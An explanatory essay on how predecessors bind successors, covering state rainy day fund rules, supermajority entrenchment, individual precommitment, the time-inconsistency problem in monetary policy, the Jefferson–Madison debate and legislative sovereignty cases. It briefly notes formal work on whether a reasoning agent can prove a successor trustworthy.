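# Binding successors: entrenchment, supermajority rules, precommitment, and the limits of proving that a successor can be trusted

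## What it means to bind a successor

To bind a successor is to act now to remove, burden or steer the choices of whoever will decide later. Legislatures do this with constitutional clauses and special voting rules, boards of directors with charter provisions, and private people with wills and locked savings accounts. The predecessor decides now, and the successor decides later in its place. They can be different people, as when an election replaces a parliament, or the same person at two times, as when someone puts the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. Precommitment means restricting one's own later choice because one expects to choose differently then. Lawyers, political theorists and economists have long argued over when binding works and when it is justified. Logicians have studied the narrower question of whether a reasoning program can prove that a successor as capable as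 itself deserves trust. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about themselves, blocks the straightforward proof.

Suppose an elected council of 100 members holds a reserve fund. By default, 51 votes are enough to spend it on anything. An election is coming, most members expect to lose their seats, and they want the money kept for emergencies. They can pass a resolution reserving the fund for emergencies, but it would do little to bind the next council, because 51 of its members could reverse it in their first week.

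American states keep funds of this kind, called "rainy day funds", for recessions and disasters. In fiscal year 2025 they held $174 billion in savings, according to Hardy, in *State savings weaken as budget pressures increase, analysis warns*. California's experience shows why the council might worry. Voters there created a reserve with compulsory annual deposits in 2004, and lawmakers emptied it in the early months of the Great Recession, as CalMatters' *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026) recounts. It was fair to use the reserve in a recession, but lawmakers spent it so quickly that the state got through the rest of the crisis on spending cuts, expensive borrowing and accounting tricks. Under a 2014 law that made withdrawals harder, lawmakers may take at most half the balance, and only after the governor declares a budget emergency and the legislature ratifies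 it. In November 2026 voters doubled the ceiling on the fund, from 10% to 20% of general fund tax revenue, and kept those withdrawal rules, according to CalMatters' *Prop. 2* (2026).

A predecessor can want such rules without thinking badly of its successor. The council's own members might be tempted if they stayed in office. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the agent no longer prefers the plan that is best today when the time comes to carry it out. The council may also want outsiders to rely on its word. For example, a lender might charge a government less interest if a later government could repudiate the debt only by a supermajority. This example comes from *Legislative Entrenchment*, in which the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) defend the power of legislatures to bind their successors.

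### Three ways to bind

The most direct way to bind a successor is to take an option away. Someone who plans to drink at a party can leave the car at home so that they can't drive back drunk. Institutions usually do this with a legal limit. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Rules Can Complicate Rainy Day Fund Withdrawals* (2020) describes a Mississippi rule that let lawmakers withdraw only $50 million a year from the state's rainy day fund, whatever its balance and however bad the shortfall. Pew, a research and policy organisation, calculated that in a three-year slump more than half of the savings would stay out of reach unless legislators suspended the limit. Because a legal limit removes an option only while the limit stands, it binds less firmly than leaving the car at home. Our council could bind its successors more firmly by spending the fund on a flood wall. No later council could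 then spend the money on anything else, even an emergency such as a fire.

A predecessor can also leave an option open but make it harder to use. A saver with a fixed-term deposit can withdraw the money early but pays a penalty. Legislatures often require more votes. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2707* (2007), which created the state's rainy day fund, requires three fifths of the members of each house to approve an appropriation from it. According to the Volcker Alliance's *Rainy Day Fund Strategies*, fifteen states require a supermajority, a share of the votes larger than a simple majority, such as three fifths or two thirds, to draw on their reserves in at least some circumstances. If the council chooses two thirds, spending the fund takes 67 votes and any 34 members can prevent it.

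Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules of its kind. Posner and Vermeule illustrate it with a hypothetical law banning bicycles from a park. An ordinary law would contain only the ban, while an entrenching law would also require a two-thirds majority in both houses to lift it. They then imagine a legislature that dislikes bicycles just as much and replaces the park's smooth concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants to bring cyclists back lacks the votes under the entrenching law, and under the gravel law it is unwilling to pay for repaving. Posner and Vermeule see no difference of substance between the two obstacles, and they ask why anyone who accepts the gravel should object to the voting rule. Whether or not that argument succeeds as constitutional law, the comparison shows that a legislature can constrain its successors by means other than voting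 rules, such as making a change expensive.

It also shows how hard it is to say where binding begins, since every law takes some effort to repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, offer two tests for telling entrenchment from ordinary inertia: whether the arrangement frustrates what a present majority wants, and whether it is now harder to change than it was to create. If 51 councillors set up the fund and 67 must agree to spend it, the rule counts as entrenched on both tests. If 67 had voted to set it up, the rule would count only on the first. On their account, survival alone doesn't show that a law is entrenched, since a law against murder lasts because nearly everyone still wants it.

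The remaining way is to choose who decides next, or to shape how that person will decide. Parents who name a guardian in their will pick someone whose judgement resembles their own, rather than writing out every decision about the child's schooling and health. Governments similarly hand monetary policy to an independent central bank, which they expect to resist demands for inflationary policy that elected politicians would find hard to refuse. Levinson and Sachs describe an older, more partisan case. After losing the American elections of 1800, the Federalists used their last weeks in power to enlarge the federal judiciary, and President Adams filled the new places with loyal Federalists appointed for life. The council could likewise hand its fund to five trustees whom it picks for long terms. If it also limits what they may do, this is delegation, in which the successor decides within bounds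 fixed beforehand.

These methods depend on one another. Trustees protect the fund only if the next council cannot easily dismiss them, so choosing the successor works best when the choice is protected by a rule that is itself hard to change. Oregon's act has the same gap, because it requires a three-fifths vote to spend the money but does not make that requirement harder to repeal than any other law. A provision that did so would be self-entrenchment, in which an entrenching rule protects itself.

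### Checking the rule and checking the successor

Years later, someone who cares about the council's fund might ask whether the rule is still in force and whether the people now in charge can be expected to decide well under it. The two questions require different evidence.

Oregon shows how little work the inquiry into the rule can take. The 2007 act allows an appropriation only if three fifths of each house approve and the legislature finds that at least one of three things has happened:

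- a forecast puts the money available for the next two-year budget at least 3% below current appropriations;
- seasonally adjusted payroll employment has fallen for two or more consecutive quarters within the past year;
- a forecast puts current revenue at least 2% below what the adopted budget assumed.

It also caps withdrawals in any two-year period at two thirds of the opening balance. The state code as of January 2023, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, words the voting rule identically, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Lawmakers might tap two reserve funds to fill Oregon’s budget deficit* (2025) reports that the same conditions still apply. Anyone who can read a statute and a forecast can check this in an afternoon.

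The exercise does not show how much the rule itself restrains legislators. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the fund held $1.9 billion, that nothing had been withdrawn since a special session in 2010, and that Democrats had enough seats to reach three fifths without Republican votes. So the voting threshold alone did not prevent the majority party from withdrawing money in 2025. The economic conditions may have restrained it more, or legislators may have preferred to save, but we cannot tell which from the text of the law.

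In early 2026, Idaho's legislators disagreed about whether the state's budget trouble was the kind its rainy-day funds were meant for. No reading of the rules would have settled the dispute, and nobody contested the balance of $1.3 billion, about 23% of general fund spending. Tax cuts had lowered the state's revenue by $453 million a year, and agencies were cutting their budgets. Democrats proposed spending $533 million of the reserves, and some Republicans also favoured drawing on them. The governor and the Republican chairmen of the budget committee answered that a state with a growing economy should keep its savings for a real downturn, according to Idaho Ed News' *Idaho has $1.3 billion in rainy-day funds* (2026). Washington State had a similar dispute, where both chambers' budget plans drew on the reserve. The Daily World's editorial *Budget needs hard choices, not rainy day fund* (2026)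 granted that a projected shortfall counts as a rainy day but still urged lawmakers to cut spending first.

The rule is easier to check than a successor's judgement because it already exists. It is a finite text, usually public, and anyone who can read it can see whether it has survived. Judging whether a successor has good judgement means assessing decisions nobody has made yet, in circumstances nobody has listed, and even the people checking may disagree about what good judgement would be. A predecessor that could foresee each of those decisions could easily decide whether to trust its successor, but it could also write the decisions down and would hardly need the successor's judgement. Abram Demski, who works on formal models of one agent's trust in another, notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that trust based on such foresight is easy and unrealistic. The Vingean principle requires that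 trust not depend on predicting exactly what the successor will do.

"Easier" does not always mean easy, since a successor can evade a rule without repealing it. In Posner and Vermeule's park example, a later legislature might order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area" to which the ban does not apply. The council's successors could label ordinary road repairs an emergency. Evasion can also happen well before anyone touches the fund. David Crane, a former adviser to Governor Schwarzenegger, told CalMatters that California's rules let governors base spending on optimistic forecasts because they know the reserve will cover a shortfall. If he is right, the reserve could end up paying for careless budgeting even if every withdrawal followed the rules.

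### Why a successor departs from a commitment

A later council may want to break into the fund because its aims differ from those of the council that created it, because it knows something the earlier council did not, or because it is making a mistake. The earlier council would want to prevent departures caused by different aims or mistakes, but would usually welcome one based on better information.

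Plato's *Statesman* (also called *Politicus*) gives the classic argument for departing from earlier instructions when better information is available. A physician about to go abroad for a long time writes down instructions because he thinks his patients will otherwise forget them. He returns earlier than planned, and a change in the winds has made a different treatment better for them. Nobody would want him to stick to his old instructions. The argument is powerful, but it depends on the physician having real skill and the same aim as before. The council has no such assurance about its successors.

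One also cannot tell from a successor's record why it acted as it did. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) found that 22 states had made at least one withdrawal when they should have been paying in. Legislators may have misjudged the business cycle, or they may have understood it perfectly well and cared more about this year's budget than about the next recession.

A binding that stops a successor with different aims tends to stop a better-informed one too. Suppose a council's rule allows a simple majority to spend a fund on damage from floods and fires, but requires 67 votes for any other use. In one year, 60 members of the new council want to spend it on a tax cut before an election. In another, engineers report that a dam above the town has cracked, and 60 members want to pay for repairs before it fails. The rule depends only on the number of votes and the stated use, so it blocks both proposals.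 It would also block a proposal based on a misread forecast, to everyone's benefit. Whether the council should bind its successor therefore depends on how often it expects each of these cases and how much good or harm the rule would do in each.

States lose when rules block or discourage the use of their reserves. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that eight states used none of their rainy day money from 2008 to 2010, during the worst downturn in state revenue for decades. One reason Missouri officials gave was a rule requiring the state to repay a third of any withdrawal in each of the next three years. Delaware closed a $750 million gap in fiscal 2010 with spending cuts and tax increases, in part because its law did not make clear whether conditions were bad enough to open the reserve. *States Should Improve the Design of Their Rainy Day Funds*, from the American budget think tank CBPP, also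 reports that some states with adequate savings found them hard to use.

Careful drafting can partly distinguish a successor with better information from one with different aims. Washington's constitution allows a withdrawal from the rainy day fund for any purpose with three fifths of each house, but requires only a simple majority when the governor declares an emergency after a catastrophe or when forecast employment growth is below 1% (Makings 2020, *How easy is it for Washington to tap the rainy day fund?*). These conditions are public facts that tend to accompany good reasons for spending, so nobody has to judge motives. In December 2019 the governor proposed taking about $300 million to address homelessness, which did not meet the conditions for the lower threshold. A few months later, as the pandemic arrived, legislators voted unanimously to withdraw $100 million, although the Pew Charitable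 Trusts note that they could probably have used the simple-majority route. Better information may win votes that a mere change of aims would not, provided everyone can see it. The cracked dam is a harder case because it is not among the listed conditions and only the engineers can see the crack.

If the council chose its successors, trustees who shared its aims could respond to the engineers' report without waiting for 67 votes. But people chosen for their views may also keep them when conditions change. Levinson and Sachs recall that the federal judges whom Republicans had placed on the bench mostly resisted the Democrats' regulatory and welfare programme early in the New Deal, in the middle of the Depression. Republicans saw this as the appointments working as intended, while Democrats saw judges following old instructions after conditions had changed.

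## Precommitment by one agent, and whether it extends to public bodies

A person can abandon a plan even when nobody has replaced them and nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who chooses the best way to spread a fixed stock of spending over a period. He asked whether the consumer would keep to that plan if free to reconsider it later, with income and desires exactly as expected, and concluded that they generally would not. People discount the future, giving a later pleasure less weight than an immediate one, and the weight can change as the pleasure comes closer. Someone may look forward to champagne on a day in September because it is their birthday, a reason that holds equally in March and August. But if the weight they give the champagne also depends on how far off the day is, that weight grows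 as the day approaches.

Suppose Ana will receive a bonus in February. She can spend it that month, which would give her 10 units of enjoyment, or save it for a trip in March, which would give her 15. She gives full weight to enjoyment in the current month and half weight to enjoyment in any later month. In January, both options are in later months, so she values spending at 5 and the trip at 7.5, and she plans to save. By February she has learned nothing new, but she now values spending at the full 10 and the trip still at 7.5, so she spends the money.

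A penalty can prevent the reversal. If Ana signs a contract in January that imposes a penalty of 3 units in February if she spends the bonus, spending is worth only 7 to her then, and she saves. Any February penalty above 2.5 units would be enough. If the penalty came in March instead, she would count it at half weight, so it would have to exceed 5. Because the contract works, she never incurs the penalty, and in January she would give up as much as 2.5 units to have the contract.

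Ana's trouble comes from the pattern of her discounting, not from impatience alone. In Strotz's model, a consumer who plans at date τ maximises the sum over all dates t of λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t). C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives, and λ is the discount, which depends on the time between τ and t. Strotz proved that the consumer will still choose the original plan at every later date only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each further month of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. If Ana halved the weight for every month of delay, then in January spending would be worth 5 and the trip 3.75, and in February they would be worth 10 and 7.5. She would be very impatient, but she would prefer spending the bonus in both months, so she would carry out her plan to spend it.

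A person who foresees the problem can precommit, as Ana does with her contract. Strotz thought this explained why people joined Christmas clubs (savings plans that paid poor interest) and why he took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to rule out plans one will not follow and choose the best of the rest. Ana would then admit in January that she is going to spend the bonus, and would not put down a deposit on a hotel. Strotz believed that people would precommit much more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also pay to keep options open. Ana's contract, for example, would charge her for repairing her boiler if it broke down in February.

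### What counts as binding oneself

The philosopher Jon Elster gave precommitment its best-known illustration in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. Elster saw in this a way for a person with a weak will to reach by indirect means what a fully rational person would simply do. He proposed five conditions for binding oneself, which Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out in turn:

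- The person makes one decision in order to make a later decision more likely.
- If the first decision changes the options available later, the new set must not contain all the old ones.
- The first decision sets some process going in the outside world.
- The first decision meets less inner resistance than the later one would have met without it.
- The person takes a positive step and does not merely leave something undone.

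Ana's contract meets all five conditions. A New Year's resolution fails the third because nothing outside the person's head has changed, and a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident fails the first. Elster read the second condition more loosely than its wording suggests, so the tempting act can remain possible. One of his examples is a smoker who tells friends that he is giving up. He can still smoke, but he will hear sarcastic comments if he does. Ana can likewise still spend her bonus, but only at a cost.

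Field experiments give some evidence about whether people want such arrangements and whether they work. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, reports a trial with a bank in the Philippines. The researchers offered 710 randomly chosen current or former clients an account that locked their deposits until a date or a target sum the client chose. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so clients had little reason to open one other than the lock. About 28% accepted. After twelve months, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Because this comparison includes those who refused, it does not merely reflect a difference between keen savers and everyone else. Women whose survey answers showed Ana's pattern of discounting were more likely to open an account,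 as one would expect if they knew their own weakness.

Karlan also tested a harsher contract, with Xavier Giné and Jonathan Zinman, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers in the Philippines could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed up. The pass rate among all those offered it was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group, and a surprise test at twelve months gave a similar result. If the offer affected only those who signed, it helped roughly 27 in every 100 of them to stop, which is a large effect for a smoking treatment.

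Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) shows how such a contract can hurt the person who signs it. She offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for falling behind. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John argues that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their temptation. The same thing would happen to Ana with a penalty of 2. In February, spending would still be worth 8 to her against 7.5 for the trip, so she would spend the bonus and incur the penalty. Judged from January, that outcome is worth 4, compared with 5 if she had no contract. A person must predict how strong a temptation will be in order to choose a penalty that helps.

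### Promises that other people have to believe

People sometimes restrict their own choices to influence somebody else. The economist Thomas Schelling explored this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If he says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $18,000. But he could first make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $18,000 would then cost him $23,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and would accept $16,000 has to settle for it. The buyer has improved his position by making one of his own options worse. The bet must be visible and hard to undo, and if the seller has made a similar bet, the sale may fall through.

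Governments face a related problem when they make promises to the public. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want anyone to build on a flood plain, because protecting the houses would cost too much. It announces that it will not pay for dams, but once the houses are there, building dams is its best option. People foresee this and build. Patents raise the same difficulty. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it.

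Nobody in these examples has weights that change, as Ana's do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains the work that won the two economists a Nobel prize, contrasts the government with Strotz's consumer. The consumer's preferences shift over time, while the government's aims stay the same and its constraints change. A promise can influence people only before they decide, so once they have decided, the government has no further reason to keep it. This happens even if the government wants only what is best for its citizens.

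Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In the Academy's version of their model, unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation πᵉ that people expected when they agreed wages:

u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

The natural rate u* is the unemployment that results when people forecast inflation correctly. If prices rise faster than they expected, wages buy less, workers become cheaper and firms hire more of them, and α measures the size of this effect. The government dislikes inflation and would also like unemployment to be some fraction k of the natural rate. It therefore tries to minimise a loss of

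½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ²

where γ is the weight it gives to inflation.

In an example where the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, the target is 4%, and α and γ are both 1, the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps its promise, unemployment is 6% and the loss is 2. If it lets inflation rise to 1%, unemployment falls to 5% and the loss is only 1, so it breaks its promise. Workers who understand this will ask for higher wages from the start. If they expect 1% inflation, the government will choose 1.5%. The government chooses the rate they expect only when they expect 2%. At that rate it gains nothing from further inflation, unemployment is back at 6%, and the loss has risen to 4. The general formula for this inflation rate is α(1 − k)u*/γ. Everyone would be better off if the government could commit itself to zero inflation.

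A government's concern for its reputation might partly substitute for a rule. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) attributes the value of rules to the guarantees they give about the government's later behaviour. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) considers a government that deals with the same public year after year and loses its trust if it cheats. Inflation then settles between the ideal rate and the higher rate that results when the government decides freely. The more heavily the government discounts the future, the closer inflation comes to the higher rate. Reputation might therefore do little to limit inflation under a government that expects to lose the next election.

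Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government hand the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If this banker gives inflation a weight of 4 in the example above, people expect inflation of only 0.5%. The banker doesn't need to promise anything, because people can rely on the banker's own preferences.

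The drawback appears after a bad shock that nobody could foresee when they agreed wages. Suppose an event such as a jump in oil prices adds two points to unemployment unless the central bank responds, and an equally likely piece of good luck takes two points off. A little extra inflation after the oil shock would soften the rise in unemployment, but a banker who hates inflation allows less of it than the public would want. The figures below follow from the same two equations, with every loss measured by the public's weight of 1.

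| Who or what decides | Average inflation | Unemployment after the bad shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, free to choose each year | 2% | 7% | 5.0 |
| Independent banker with a weight of 4 on inflation | 0.5% | 7.6% | 3.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Enforceable rule with the best response to each shock | 0% | 7% | 3.0 |

The independent banker does better than both the government and the fixed rule, although unemployment swings more widely than under the government. This agrees with Rogoff's general result that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The rule in the last row does best, but somebody would have to list every shock in advance and make sure the bank followed the list.

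Experience suggests that such a list would be hard to write. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that Milton Friedman wanted the American constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Friedman did not foresee that new ways of paying would make the demand for money very unstable, and Rogoff thinks the amendment would have been a mistake. Other economists proposed an escape clause that suspends the rule after a large enough shock. Rogoff believes that central banks should have used such a clause sooner in 2008 and that their delay made the recession deeper and longer. But an escape clause also gives the public a reason to doubt the rule, because a central bank that can set aside its target in an emergency might call too many things an emergency. The council's successors might do the same with its reserve fund.

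When Rogoff first tried to publish his proposal, referees objected that an "independent" central bank was only a veil, which the government could remove whenever it liked. Rogoff answers that independence makes interference hard enough to matter, even if not impossible. He points out that 45 countries had inflation above 40% as recently as 1992, and that inflation fell in one country after another around the time each made its central bank more independent. Cheap imports from China and the spread of computers also helped, but he gives independence the largest role. The timing supports his view but does not prove it, because a country tired of inflation might both reform its central bank and accept higher interest rates. Argentina and Venezuela, where governments undermined central bank independence, still had high inflation in 2019.

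### Binding people who never agreed

Kydland and Prescott could leave aside the question of whose plan should win, because all the citizens in their examples are alike and the government shares their aims. A constitution applies to people who disagree with one another and mostly had no part in writing it. Strotz had already noticed that the question arises even for a single person. Because a person's preferences change over time, he thought of the individual as a series of different individuals and compared them to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the yearly income of an estate and favours some brothers over others. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with favourites of his own. The current head could set up an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites more while he still can. Strotz saw no neutral way to say which brother's wishes ought to count.

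In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. To work out how long one generation could bind the next, he used a French table of mortality to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who could have consented to a law would be dead, so he rounded up and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after 19 years. He rejected the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often keep a majority from getting its way, and a law that expires by itself does not depend on a majority overcoming these obstacles.

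Madison answered in February 1790. He feared that a constitution which lapsed every 19 years would never win the public's attachment, and that the country might find itself without a government between one constitution and the next. People would be reluctant to buy property if the laws protecting it were about to expire. Some debts paid for things that later generations would enjoy, and he thought it fair that those generations should help to repay them. His main example was the debt from the War of Independence. He also argued that people tacitly agree to a law when they could revoke it and do not. Without tacit agreement, he said, even majority rule would have no basis, since each person who came of age would have to consent to it separately.

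Madison's practical objections are good, and Jefferson's figure is also weak because people come of age every day, not in batches 19 years apart. The argument from tacit consent works less well for entrenched rules. If 51 members of a council can repeal a rule and leave it alone for years, their silence is some evidence that they accept it, but if repeal takes 67 votes, the rule can survive while 60 members want it gone. Elster's fifth condition raises another doubt. He holds that binding oneself requires a positive step, because people who prefer not to leave a situation would not necessarily have chosen to enter it. On his account, a generation that merely keeps an old constitution may have accepted it but has not bound itself.

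Two centuries later, the political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional rules with an argument that relies less on consent, which Kis summarises in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. A crowd cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide. If the voting procedure were open to challenge at every meeting, the losers of each vote could demand a different procedure and no decision would stand. By making the procedure hard to change, the framers of a constitution allow later generations to govern themselves. On this view, rules about who votes and how votes are counted make democratic decisions possible rather than restricting democracy.

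The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that settling a procedure in advance differs from precommitment, because a procedure leaves the outcome open, whereas Ulysses ruled out a particular act. A constitutional ban on some kinds of law, enforced by judges, is closer to what Ulysses did. But Waldron denied that the framers' relation to later citizens was like that of the sober Ulysses to the enchanted one. Ulysses knew that his later judgement would be worse. When a later majority disagrees with the framers about rights or justice, both sides may have thought carefully, and nothing shows that the earlier opinion is the community's true one. Communities do sometimes panic, but Waldron thought that a rule delaying legislation would deal with that. Ana's case supports him here, because if her decision to spend took a month to come into force, she would compare both pleasures from a distance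 and choose to save.

Waldron's other objection is that constitutional precommitment depends on the judgment of those who enforce it. Ulysses's crew carried out precise orders, but judges must decide for themselves what abstract phrases require. Rothwell recounts Waldron's example of a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend at a party. Whether he drives home depends on what the friend decides at midnight, so the drinker has given up some control over the result. Rothwell sees nothing wrong with that, because someone who expects to be drunk wants someone else to decide. Her answer works for the drinker, who chose the friend and gave the instruction himself, but most citizens chose neither the judges nor the text they interpret.

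Kis accepts both differences that Waldron describes but thinks they prove too much. Members of parliament are also a small group who often disagree with most voters and follow their own judgement instead of detailed instructions. If those facts disqualify courts, they seem to disqualify the elected legislatures that Waldron wants to defend. Kis proposes a different reason for precommitment. People who are equally calm at both times may still have grounds to think that one procedure will reach correct decisions more often than another, and to protect the better one against easy change. This reason does not require treating later citizens as drunk or bewitched, but it makes the case for an entrenched procedure depend on how well the procedure works. That case would be equally strong if a foreign power had imposed the procedure, so it gives little support to the idea that a people has bound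 itself.

Elster came to doubt that idea too. In 1979 he had suggested in passing that regular elections were the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew the suggestion, writing that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He argued that a person has a part that can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group within a society has a natural claim to speak for the whole. Constitutions may therefore bind other people rather than their authors. He also doubted whether they bind at all. Ulysses could rely on ropes and a crew, but apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, nothing outside a society can enforce its commitments, and even those bodies can penalize a breach but not prevent it. If the framers make amendment easy, the constitution may fail to restrain the country when restraint is most needed. If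 they make it very hard, the country may be unable to save itself in an emergency. Rogoff's central banker faces much the same choice between credibility and flexibility.

Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon. He doubted that constitutions bind, but she points out that his own earlier work counted the smoker's announcement to friends as self-binding, although it left smoking possible. She argues that he therefore had no reason to demand that a constitution make any act impossible. This seems right, because a rule that makes a commitment harder to break can change what people do, as the savings and smoking experiments showed for individuals. John's clients show, however, that the deterrent may be too weak.

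Her reply to the other doubt is more radical. She rejects the assumption, which she finds on both sides of the debate, that a commitment must be one's own choice. In her view, people have many commitments they never chose, because of the kind of world they live in. Humans cannot survive without society, and a society collapses if too many of its members starve, flee or revolt. Every generation faces these facts whether or not a constitution mentions them. Constitutions protect certain things because they already matter, so citizens may be committed to them even without having consented. She grants that unchosen constitutional limits are undemocratic, and thinks they are meant to be.

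This explains why a new generation does not start with a clean slate, but it justifies much less than the defenders of constitutional precommitment wanted. The facts of survival are compatible with many different constitutions, including harsh ones, and rarely give a reason to prefer one voting rule to another. The council's successors will have to cope with floods whatever their predecessors decided, but that does not show that they should need 67 votes to spend the reserve on anything else.

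## Whether a legislature can bind the next one

English and American lawyers have traditionally held that one legislature cannot bind the next by passing an ordinary law. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) trained lawyers in both countries, wrote that "acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not", meaning that an act cannot take power away from later parliaments. He reasoned that Parliament has no superior on earth, and that an earlier Parliament would be a superior if its laws could bind the present one. His example was a statute of Henry VII under which no one was to be condemned for treason, by Parliament or otherwise, for having served the king actually on the throne. This protection held in ordinary trials, but it could not stop a later Parliament from condemning someone by statute.

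Parliament acted on the same view in 1716. A 1694 law had limited each Parliament to three years, and the sitting members raised the limit to seven, allowing themselves up to four more years without an election. Posner and Vermeule count the 1694 law as an entrenchment that a later Parliament overturned.

The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for elected legislatures. In *Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Co. v. Debolt* (1853), a company argued that earlier Ohio legislation protected it from a new tax. The Court upheld the tax, and Chief Justice Taney wrote that no legislature could "disarm their successors" of powers that the people had given to the legislative body, unless the state's constitution authorised it to. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Court let the Ohio legislature move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" at Canfield, because each legislature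 has the same power over such matters as the one before. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) restated the rule and cited Blackstone, although the government lost that case for a different reason.

### How a later statute repeals an earlier one

A legislature can repeal a statute expressly or by passing another that contradicts it. When two statutes seem to conflict, a court first looks for a reading that lets both stand. If there is none, the later statute prevails, which lawyers call the last-in-time rule. For example, if a council in 2020 forbids the sale of the town hall and in 2026 authorises it without mentioning the earlier decision, the sale can go ahead.

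Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)*, a post on a blog about legislative law, quotes a passage from *Winstar* under which even the legislature that enacted a general law may repeal or disregard it. The rule against binding successors would therefore also prevent a legislature from binding itself until the next election.

Legislatures can make accidental repeal less likely. The American National Emergencies Act provides that no later law overrides it unless that law refers to the act and declares that it overrides it. Posner and Vermeule call such a provision partially entrenched. A simple majority can still repeal the act, but it must do so openly, which makes it harder for an interest group to slip an exception into a long bill. If our council protected its emergency fund this way, 51 members could still spend the money on a tax cut, but they would have to announce that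 they were lifting the protection.

A clause requiring 67 votes for repeal goes much further. If 55 members later voted to repeal it, the repeal would stand under the last-in-time rule. But that rule assumes that a legislature always has the same powers, and a legal system could work differently.

### Two kinds of sovereign parliament

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that calling a parliament all-powerful is ambiguous. In a passage quoted in Doran's *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (2018), he compared the two meanings to two ideas of an all-powerful God. One God has the same powers at every moment and therefore cannot reduce them. The other can do anything, including destroy his own omnipotence for the future. Hart called a parliament's power "continuing" if it resembles the first God's and "self-embracing" if it resembles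 the second's.

Suppose a parliament votes by simple majority to ban fishing in a bay and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. Ten years later, 55% of the members vote to lift it. If the parliament's power is continuing, the vote succeeds, because the two-thirds clause never had legal force. If its power is self-embracing, the vote fails and fishing in the bay remains illegal.

A parliament with continuing power cannot give the fishing towns a legal guarantee that a later majority will keep the ban. A parliament with self-embracing power can, but it may then be unable to lift the ban when the fish recover. Blackstone's appeal to sovereignty does not settle which power a parliament has, because a sovereign can equally be described as able to limit itself. Hart thought that logic did not require either arrangement. A country has whichever one its courts and officials accept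 as the test of valid law, and in Britain they had accepted continuing power.

### Changing the manner and form of legislation

Hart also distinguished between removing a topic from a parliament's reach and changing the procedure for legislating on it. A statute might, for example, require a referendum before a bill on some topic becomes law. Lawyers call this prescribing the "manner and form" of later legislation. In a passage that Point of Order quotes, Hart suggested that such a statute might be consistent even with the rule that Parliament cannot bind its successors, because it transfers power over the topic to a new body made up of the two houses and the voters. On that view, a two-thirds clause could likewise redefine Parliament, for one purpose, as Parliament acting by a two-thirds majority.

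This argument can justify too much. A clause requiring 99% of the votes also prescribes a procedure, but in practice it removes the topic from the legislature's control. Chief Justice King of South Australia raised this problem in *West Lakes v South Australia* (1980). He said that at some point a special majority would look like an attempt to deprive a parliament of its powers, but he did not need to say where that point lay.

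The leading case on manner and form is *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*. In 1929 the state's parliament provided that no bill to abolish its upper house, the Legislative Council, or to repeal this provision could go to the governor for assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. Labor won the next election, and in 1930 both houses passed one bill to repeal the provision and another to abolish the Council, without a referendum on either. Members of the Council sued to keep the bills from receiving assent. The Australian High Court ruled for them three to two, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, agreed in 1932.

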